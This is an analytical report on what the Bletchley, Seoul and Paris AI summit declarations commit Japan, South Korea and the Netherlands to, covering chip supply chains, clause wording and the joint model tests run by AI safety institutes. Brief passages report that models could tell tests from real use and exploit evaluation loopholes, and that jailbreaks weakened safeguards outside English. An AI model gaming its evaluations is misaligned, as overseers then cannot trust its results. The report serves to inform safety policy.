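# What the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI declarations commit Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to

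## The summits, the three countries and their part in making AI chips

Since November 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced one or more joint texts describing the benefits and risks of AI and, in places, what the participants intended to do about them. These texts carry political weight but create no duties under international law.

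Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have taken part in the summits from the beginning. They are important to AI in large part because their companies supply machines, materials and memory that chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips. Some of these products have almost no other suppliers. The three governments' promises about AI therefore matter well beyond their own AI industries.

### Four summits and seven texts

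The United Kingdom hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The UK government published the declaration and the other texts of the first two summits.

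On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller and more senior group discussed how governments might test new models. It included leaders from ten countries and the EU and executives of ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK, as chair, recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). Summit participants also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

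South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, again with one day for leaders and one for ministers. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), concerns cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Sixteen companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments on 21 May.

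Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative followed on 22 May with the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and sent a delegation to Seoul, but it is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

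France held the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with heads of state and government attending. Its main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. A week before the summit, EU officials asked the member states' representatives to approve the text as a non-binding instrument (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

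India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It included a leaders' plenary and a ministerial dialogue, and about 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Endorsements of the declaration have grown from an early count of 88 to 92 on the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text. The 92 are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

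The summits' focus changed over time. The Week contrasts the first three summits, which emphasized frontier risks and safety guardrails, with India's, which focused on economic growth and social inclusion. That contrast fits Bletchley and Seoul better than Paris, where inclusion and sustainability were already in the statement's title.

| Text | Date | Participants | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands |
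|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Named | Named | Named |
| Safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, with ten companies | Named | Named | Only through the EU |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Named | Named | Only through the EU |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Named | Named | Only through the EU |
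| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Named | Named | Named |
| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and international organisations | Named | Named | Named |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Named | Named | Named |

The Dutch government is not listed in any of the three leaders' texts, which are the safety-testing statement, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent. The EU is listed, but France, Germany and Italy also appear under their own names, so the EU was not standing in for its members generally. The Netherlands is connected to these texts only through the EU. A footnote to the safety-testing statement extends the word "governments" to international organisations acting within their own legislative or executive powers. A line about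 what "governments plan" to do therefore applies to the EU where it has the power to act, but not directly to the Dutch government.

### Frontier AI, compute and accelerators

The Bletchley and Seoul texts deal mainly with frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration describes this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models", as well as some narrower systems that could have harmful capabilities at that level.

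The definition specifies no model size, test score or amount of computing power, so a regulator can tell whether a model belongs to the frontier only by comparing it with other models. The meaning of "today" also changes over time, so a system that was at the frontier in November 2023 has long since fallen behind it, even though the system itself has not changed and may be no safer.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model. It is often measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers get more compute by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. According to the chair's summary, Sunak attributed the unprecedented speed of AI development to better chips and more computing power in a speech a week before Bletchley.

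These chips are AI accelerators, built for the calculations that AI models require, which mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator needs circuits that can do this quickly and memory that can deliver the numbers fast enough to keep the circuits busy. The numbers include the model's parameters, the values it learned in training.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which does the second job, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. The amount of HBM determines how many parameters can sit close to the computation before a developer has to split the model across several accelerators, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis of a US-led chip alliance by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. For example, the parameters of a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, so storing them requires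 two accelerators with 100 gigabytes of HBM each. More memory per accelerator means fewer splits and less time lost passing data between chips.

### What each country supplies

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, US companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors, and South Korean companies make the memory. Dutch and Japanese suppliers equip the factories. The institute counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market.

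The Netherlands contributes to AI chipmaking through lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines that use it.

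ASML sells few EUV machines. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) gave its capacity for the year as around 65 "low NA" EUV systems, the established generation of the machine, and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had also considered adding a further 30% for 2028, which would make roughly 110, and that customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. In the third quarter, ASML's sales reached €11.7 billion and its net profit rose to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year before. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reported the company's warning that it could not keep up with AI demand.

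South Korea's strength is in HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%. Micron, an American company, had nearly all of the rest. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Their combined share changed much less, from 79% in each of the previous four quarters to 83%. Because both companies are South Korean, the shift between them makes almost no difference to which government has authority over the world's HBM.

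The same two companies lead in DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, but less decisively. Together they had 63% of that market in the second quarter, and a Chinese producer, CXMT, had risen from 4% to 10% within a year. South Korea's position therefore looks firmer in the memory that accelerators use than in memory as a whole.

Japan's part is harder to put into one number because it covers many products. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the country as the leader in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery for chipmaking. The materials include silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a lithography machine exposes. The machinery includes the machines that spread photoresist over the wafer and develop it after exposure, without which a factory has little use for an ASML machine.

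Lithography machines need spare parts and servicing but run for years after delivery, so a halt in Dutch sales would slow the growth of chip production long before it reduced the output of existing factories. Factories use up photoresist and wafers continuously, and every new accelerator needs its own HBM, so an interruption in supply from Japan or South Korea would affect current production much sooner, once stocks ran out.

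Some people have proposed a chip production cap, which would limit how many AI accelerators manufacturers may make in a given period. No government has adopted one. A cap would need Dutch, South Korean and Japanese cooperation because a factory that wanted to exceed the limit would still depend on suppliers in those countries, and their own governments have the most direct authority over them. A cap would restrict the total number of chips made, whereas export controls restrict who may buy chips or equipment.

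### How to grade a clause

Summit texts are easy to overrate, partly because the governments that negotiate them also announce them. The UK government's press release from the Seoul summit, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, described an agreement that "has committed nations to work together to launch an international network". The wording of the Seoul Statement of Intent itself is much weaker than a commitment. In it, the leaders wrote that they "articulate our shared ambition to develop an international network".

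Clauses in these texts come in three grades. A recognition states that something is true. When ministers in Seoul wrote that "we recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks", they accepted that role but did not promise a framework. An intention states a plan or aim. An undertaking is a promise to do something specific, such as publish test results or open an institute.

The verb is the first thing to check when grading a clause, but it can mislead. An undertaking needs both a promise and an act that an outsider could recognise when it happened. In the same ministerial statement, governments declared themselves "committed" to supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation. The verb is strong, but almost any industrial policy would satisfy such a broad aim, so the clause is better read as an intention.

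The next questions after the grade are who must act, by when, and who checks. In paragraph 1.6 of the ministerial statement, for example, the ministers wrote that "we plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate". They planned to work through their AI safety institutes or "other relevant institutions". Evaluation datasets are sets of questions or tasks for testing models.

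The word "plan" makes this an intention. It covers the signatory governments, including all three countries, and the phrase "other relevant institutions" means that a government can take part without founding a safety institute. No date is set, nobody has the job of checking, and no government has to report what it has shared. The words "as appropriate" also let each government judge which datasets, if any, are suitable for sharing. If Japan shared a large collection of tests and the Netherlands shared nothing, both could say they had acted consistently with the paragraph.

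## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration is a little over a thousand words long. Its first three paragraphs discuss AI in general, covering its potential benefits for health, education and the climate and its risks to privacy, fairness and human rights. The countries called these issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but promised nothing in those paragraphs. Most of the text and most of the promises are about frontier AI.

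### Frontier AI and its risks

The declaration's definition of frontier AI mainly covers general-purpose models, including foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It also covers "relevant specific narrow AI". The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a definition that the UK government used around the time of the summit, which mentioned only general-purpose models. The addition makes sense for biology, where a specialised tool for designing proteins could be dangerous even if it cannot hold a conversation. The countries did not explain which narrow systems are "relevant", so each government can decide for itself.

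The countries named two ways in which frontier AI could cause substantial harm. One is "intentional misuse", such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. The other is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means that a system does something other than what people wanted. The countries added that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying problems such as disinformation.

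The declaration's wording on control is mild enough to describe anything from a chatbot that misreads an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down. The blunter phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the declaration, but the UK government used it a day later in the chair's summary, which lists it among the harms that participants found particularly pressing.

The countries recognised that the strongest capabilities of these models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. A recognition is the weakest grade of clause, and this one gives no probability or timescale and does not define "catastrophic". The countries also described "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" as especially urgent, so the urgency applies to understanding the actions rather than taking them.

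### Promises to cooperate

The firmest verb the countries applied to themselves is "resolve", which they used in four sentences. All four also contain the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", so a government can act on any of them through bodies it already belongs to.

The broadest of the four is the resolve "to work together in an inclusive manner" to ensure AI that is human-centric, trustworthy, responsible and safe. Despite its wording, this is a statement of intention. A government keeps the promise by taking part in almost any international work on AI, and would break it only by pulling out of practically all such work. All three countries were already taking part before they signed. Japan held the presidency of the G7, whose Hiroshima AI Process had just produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. South Korea and the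 Netherlands had jointly hosted a summit on military AI in February 2023. Unsafe AI would not prove a breach either, because nobody could say which signatory had failed to "ensure" safety.

The next promise concerns frontier AI and is somewhat more demanding. The countries resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation, and broaden it with further countries" in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, including at future AI Safety Summits. A government that did only as much joint work in 2024 as in 2023 would arguably have failed to "intensify" its cooperation. South Korea had a good early claim to have kept this promise, since it had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). New Zealand joined later, which counts as broadening.

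A government would clearly breach the declaration if it stopped attending the summits and withdrew its experts from joint work on frontier risk without putting anything in their place. Lesser backsliding would be hard to prove because the countries recorded no starting level of cooperation and set no date by which it should have grown.

### How the qualifiers work

In the sentence on frontier AI, "as appropriate" applies only to the verb "act". The countries resolved to identify and understand the risks without reservation, but to act on them only when that seemed appropriate. If tests showed a new model giving real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, the signatories would be expected to study that result together, but not to keep the model off their markets.

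The declaration uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times. Each government decides for itself what is appropriate, as it does under the Seoul ministers' clause on sharing datasets.

A second qualifier, "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", appears twice, both times in connection with domestic policy. It allows governments to classify and regulate risks differently. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which would apply in the Netherlands, and the phrase left it free to regulate more strictly than other signatories. A country with no AI law could also rely on it. The chair's summary of the summit records the view of many participants that national rules can be compatible without being uniform.

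The declaration advises only that countries "should consider the importance of" an approach to regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation, so a government could follow this advice and still choose a different approach.

### What the countries expect of developers

In the declaration, the countries stated that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially unusually powerful and potentially harmful ones, and mentioned safety testing and evaluations as ways of meeting it. No company signed the declaration, and the governments did not promise to enforce anything.

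The countries also "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. Because this transparency applies to plans, a developer could publish a plan for testing its models, keep every result secret and still do what the governments encouraged.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published safety policies a few days earlier, at the UK's prompting. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the policies in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* but found that they lacked key detail and needed oversight from academics and civil society. He also read the responsibility clause more broadly than its wording requires, taking the responsible "actors" to include the governments of the countries where the companies are based.

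None of the seven companies was Japanese, South Korean or Dutch, so the clause mostly concerned firms that the three governments had little authority over. It does not cover suppliers such as ASML or SK Hynix, and the declaration has no clause on hardware.

According to the chair's summary, participants discussed stronger measures at the summit, and several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Participants also suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that governments should test models early in training. They discussed limits on how often a model may fail and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The summary does not attribute these ideas to particular countries. None of them are in the declaration, which the countries had agreed on the first day. Participants left them for the later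 summits in South Korea and France.

### Shared evidence and separate policies

After the paragraph on developers, the countries set out a two-part agenda for addressing frontier risk. The first part is to identify "safety risks of shared concern", build a shared scientific understanding of them, and keep that understanding up to date as capabilities increase. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". A risk-based policy puts stricter requirements on more dangerous systems.

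The second part calls for "respective" policies, so the countries would build evidence jointly but each would make its own policies, "collaborating as appropriate". The list of what those policies include is fairly concrete: metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, research, expertise within government, and more transparency from private developers.

The agenda "will focus on" these things, so both parts are intentions. The policy part is still easier to check than most of the declaration, because anyone can ask whether the Japanese, South Korean or Dutch government has a policy on frontier risk and employs people who can test a model. A government with neither would have departed from the agenda, but one with a weak policy and a small team would not have, because the countries set no minimum.

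The UK government described the part on shared evidence in stronger terms than the text uses. Scully (2023), a junior minister for science and technology, told Parliament a week after the summit that the declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared understanding of the risks. Scully did not use such language about national policies. The declaration also does not require any government to change its policy if the shared evidence shows that a risk has become severe.

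### The research network and the dialogue

Of the four promises, the resolve to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" comes closest to a concrete commitment, because an outsider can see whether a network exists. A government would keep this promise by paying for research, lending staff or sharing results with other members, and break it by contributing nothing. However, the network "encompasses" existing collaboration between countries as well as new work, so a government could count a joint university project from before the summit as its support.

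Government testing bodies did go on to cooperate in a recognisable network. UK AISI, the British institute, became its coordinator for 2026, and members have been comparing methods for evaluating AI. They agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but have not settled how to do so.

The last promise is to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" and to continue research on frontier AI safety. A government keeps this promise by attending the meetings and continuing at least some research. The countries also looked forward to "meeting again in 2024", the only date they set, and met in Seoul that year.

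Dialogue has since spread well beyond the summits. In July 2026 the United Nations brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes this and other large meetings that summer. The promise of dialogue commits governments only to talk, which they can do for years while moving further apart, as the Brookings title suggests.

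### The International AI Safety Report

The declaration's one lasting joint product was a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which the declaration itself does not mention. The UK announced on the summit's second day that the countries present had agreed to support the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) presented this support as part of the countries' commitment to shared evidence, and listed Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among those represented. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and provided the secretariat. The writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

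Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country nominates one person. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get its members to agree, but Bengio decides if they cannot, so no country has a veto. A member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

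The July 2025 list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes one nominee from each of the three countries. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The Netherlands nominated Haroon Sheikh of the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, and South Korea nominated Lee Kyoung Mu. Members also agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries. This is a real but small contribution, because each country provides only one adviser and its government has no obligation to act on the findings.

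An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK will keep running the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. The writers also issued two shorter updates in 2025, the second on technical safeguards and risk management, as the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) records.

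The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright from the first edition. This brought the report closer to the specific concerns of the declaration's frontier paragraph.

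Several findings relate directly to those concerns. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence had also grown that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing before release had become less reliable because more models could tell a test from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

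Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The declaration does not resolve this dilemma, since each government decides when it is appropriate to act. At Seoul in 2024, leaders including those of Japan and South Korea affirmed that they intended to use the report to guide their policies, but again only "where appropriate".

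The report lost important political backing when the United States, which still had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, did not back the 2026 edition. China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did back it.

A second scientific body now works alongside it. The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for terms that began in February 2026, and Japan and South Korea are among the countries represented, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers a wider range of subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as warning that science cannot guarantee that increasingly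 capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

### Reactions to the declaration

People who thought the declaration mattered pointed mainly to who had agreed to it. China and the United States had both accepted the sentence about catastrophic harm. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) begins with their representatives, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, sharing a stage at the opening. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the consensus "tremendously heartening" and took it as a sign that countries have more room for agreement on AI than people often think. Some foreign policy analysts hoped for more, telling Sim in *AI deal shows China and US can work together* that the two powers might cooperate on regulating AI while competing in other technologies.

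Critics found hardly any obligations in the declaration. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the text as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and counted only one "commitment", the resolve to work together. It found no advance on the ethics recommendation that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted in 2021. That count leaves out the other three promises, including both that specifically concern frontier AI. The criticism still holds when they are included, because none of them created a new institution or required a government to change its rules.

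Martha Bennett, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the declaration would have no "real impact on how AI is regulated", and argued that the countries would never have agreed to it if it had contained meaningful detail about regulation. If she is right, the two assessments are compatible, and China and the United States could accept the same description of the risk because doing so required nothing of them. Wu's remarks at the summit fit this explanation. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023) reported Wu as insisting that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", which does not suggest a government preparing its public for limits.

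In comments published by the University of Oxford, the philosopher Carissa Véliz said it was too early to judge the summit. Véliz thought that symbolism sometimes makes a difference, and that the summit would have succeeded if it led to an adequate and binding agreement but failed if it left only nice photos and "a toothless and vague declaration".

The symbolism has since faded somewhat. China was not part of the safety-testing statement on the summit's second day and is not listed as a signatory of the Seoul ministers' text, and the United States has stepped back from the joint report. But officials in Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands who want stricter rules for frontier AI can still cite the sentence about catastrophic harm as a description of the danger that both China and the United States accepted.

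## The leaders' texts on safety testing and safety institutes

On the second day at Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed who should test a new frontier model and when, a narrower question than the declaration had addressed. The UK recorded their answer in the safety-testing statement. In May 2024 the same governments returned to the subject in the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which led to a network of government institutes that test models together. All three texts name Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands.

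### Testing before and after release

According to the UK government's record, the participants considered it critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously "before and after they are deployed". Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still withhold the model, and later tests can find what the earlier ones missed.

The participants gave developers the job of devising and conducting safety tests. Governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", meaning tests by someone other than the developer. These tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially ones that threaten national security or public safety.

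This clause is worded as a recognition, and a government could satisfy it by leaving the tests to a private evaluator. It also covers only models "developed within their countries". None of the ten companies at the session was Japanese or South Korean, so in 2023 the role fell mostly to the United States and the UK. The clause would matter more to Japan and South Korea once one of their own companies developed a frontier model. A government whose citizens use a foreign model is still responsible for protecting them, but the text gives it no right to examine the model.

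The governments "will plan to" share the outcomes of evaluations with other countries where a company will deploy the model, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". This wording puts even the planning in the future. If American testers found a dangerous capability in an American model and did not tell Japan, the US government could cite security and still comply with the text.

Governments also plan to invest in their own testing capability, "depending on their circumstances". Other plans cover staff exchanges, joint research and shared testing methods. Only the UK went further, saying that the first milestone of its newly launched AI Safety Institute would be an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

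No company promised in the statement to hand over a model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) quoted a blog post by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which pointed out that the UK institute could therefore test a model only if the company agreed. Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators.

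Governments have since negotiated their own agreements with AI developers. In 2024 the US institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out how it would receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. South Korea signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, becoming the fourth country to form a security partnership with the company after the US, the UK and Japan, according to IANS's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026). The South Korean institute and OpenAI will prepare an evaluation framework and exchange technical information on testing in Korean. Japan and South Korea therefore each have a direct agreement with at least one American developer, which the Bletchley plan for sharing between governments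 did not give them.

### How far the chair speaks for the others

The safety-testing statement's full title describes it as a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". The UK wrote it in the third person, using phrases such as "the participants acknowledged" and "governments plan", whereas the countries wrote "we resolve" in the Bletchley Declaration. The statement does not record that Japan, South Korea or anyone else approved the wording. It is decent evidence of what the Japanese and South Korean leaders were willing to have the host attribute to them, but weaker evidence that they accepted each phrase.

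In Seoul, the leaders opened the Statement of Intent by "acknowledging" the chair's statement. Both governments thus publicly recognized it without contesting or endorsing it. They repeated few of its plans, and neither Seoul text includes testing before release.

In November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer cooperation on AI safety at an international meeting in France but did not sign the closing document, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Participants don't have to decide whether to sign a chair's statement, so it is easier to issue but weaker evidence of a commitment.

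### The Seoul Declaration

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". Because this support is for work already under way, no leader promised to found anything, and a research programme would fit the wording as well as an institute would. Japan and South Korea both have institutes now, but the declaration did not require either country to set one up.

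The leaders also "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" and to share best practices by building networks between these bodies. This expresses an intention and sets no minimum amount of cooperation, though a government that refused to let its institute work with any other would have trouble reconciling that with the declaration.

The clause closest to Japan's interests concerns the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which dates from Japan's G7 presidency. In Seoul the leaders wrote that they "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of the code, which means helping companies put it into practice. South Korea is not a G7 member, so it was supporting a code it had no part in negotiating. The clause does not oblige either government to make companies follow the code.

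Japanese and South Korean officials met in Seoul on 21 October 2026 for a second round of AI talks. They discussed frontier AI and the Hiroshima Process and agreed to keep meeting regularly (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催*).

The leaders "aim to strengthen" wider cooperation through existing bodies, including the UN, the G7, the Council of Europe and the OECD, but gave none of them new powers over frontier AI. The Netherlands was not at the leaders' session, but it can take part in much of this work because it belongs to several of these bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe.

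The leaders wrote "we will" only once in the declaration, when they promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance. The wording is firm, but one well-attended conference would probably fulfil the promise. Computer Weekly judged that the declaration mainly repeated what the countries had said at Bletchley, which seems right for most of its nine paragraphs. The main exception is the safety institutes, which the leaders covered at greater length in the annex.

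### What the Statement of Intent says may happen

In the annex, which Japan's foreign ministry published together with the declaration, the leaders expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. They hoped to make their testing methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could use what another had built or found. They then listed what the steps "may include":

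- using existing initiatives
- strengthening one another's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate"
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations, datasets and criteria, or creating them jointly, "where appropriate"
- setting up shared technical resources for safety research
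- promoting appropriate research security, such as protecting sensitive work from theft

The words "may include" make the listed items optional, so a government could choose two, ignore the other five and still act consistently with the text. Information about models would probably be the most valuable item for Japan and South Korea, since the institutes with the best access to frontier models are American and British. But the phrase "as appropriate" makes it easy for governments to withhold that information.

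The leaders also intended to coordinate their work, define priorities and "report progress". They did not say to whom or by when.

### The launch of the network

The sentence about a "shared ambition" to develop an international network is the least definite in the annex, but it had the most visible result. On 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul session, institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the United States would be the first chair.

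According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent but did not become members of the network, while Kenya became a member without having signed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each priority begins with "we plan", and sharing the results of domestic tests again depends on what is "appropriate". South Korea made a firmer commitment at the launch, pledging $7.2 million over four years for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, according to SIIA, a US software industry association. No clause in the leaders'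 texts specifies both a sum and a period, as this pledge does.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports on these exercises to establish what each member did. They found no exercise later than July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Leads | Japan | South Korea | EU AI Office |
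|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | No documented role | No documented role | No documented role |
| February 2025: languages and cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore, Japan, UK | Co-led the language tests and ran its own in Japanese | Translated and reviewed Korean material | Gave input |
| July 2025: AI agents | Several, mostly unnamed | Singapore, UK | Checked labels; translated and reviewed Japanese material | Ran its own variations; analysed cybersecurity records | Ran cybersecurity tests |

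The pilot revealed more about the institutes' testing methods than about the model. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The institutes compared code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how long it let the model reason. After corrections, Singapore's result was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

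On a reading test, the US team wrote more detailed instructions than the UK team and had the model reason step by step. The US team recorded a score of 82.7, and the UK team recorded 73.3. If a government ever tied a legal duty to a test score, a gap of this size could lead two competent institutes to disagree about whether the duty applied to the same model.

In February 2025 the members tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They took about 700 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and intellectual property, and translated them into nine languages. Some prompts came from a dataset built at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its judgements. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found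 that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, including in Japanese and Mandarin as well as in languages with less training data. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

Adan and colleagues report that the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. If the human reviewers were right, a government relying on the automated scores would have misjudged nearly one in five Japanese answers. Japan's contribution of people who could read the answers was therefore more valuable than it might seem.

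In the same exercise, the UK led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, for which Japan and South Korea translated tasks. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) against taking either set of results as a sign that a model was unsafe or "appropriate for release".

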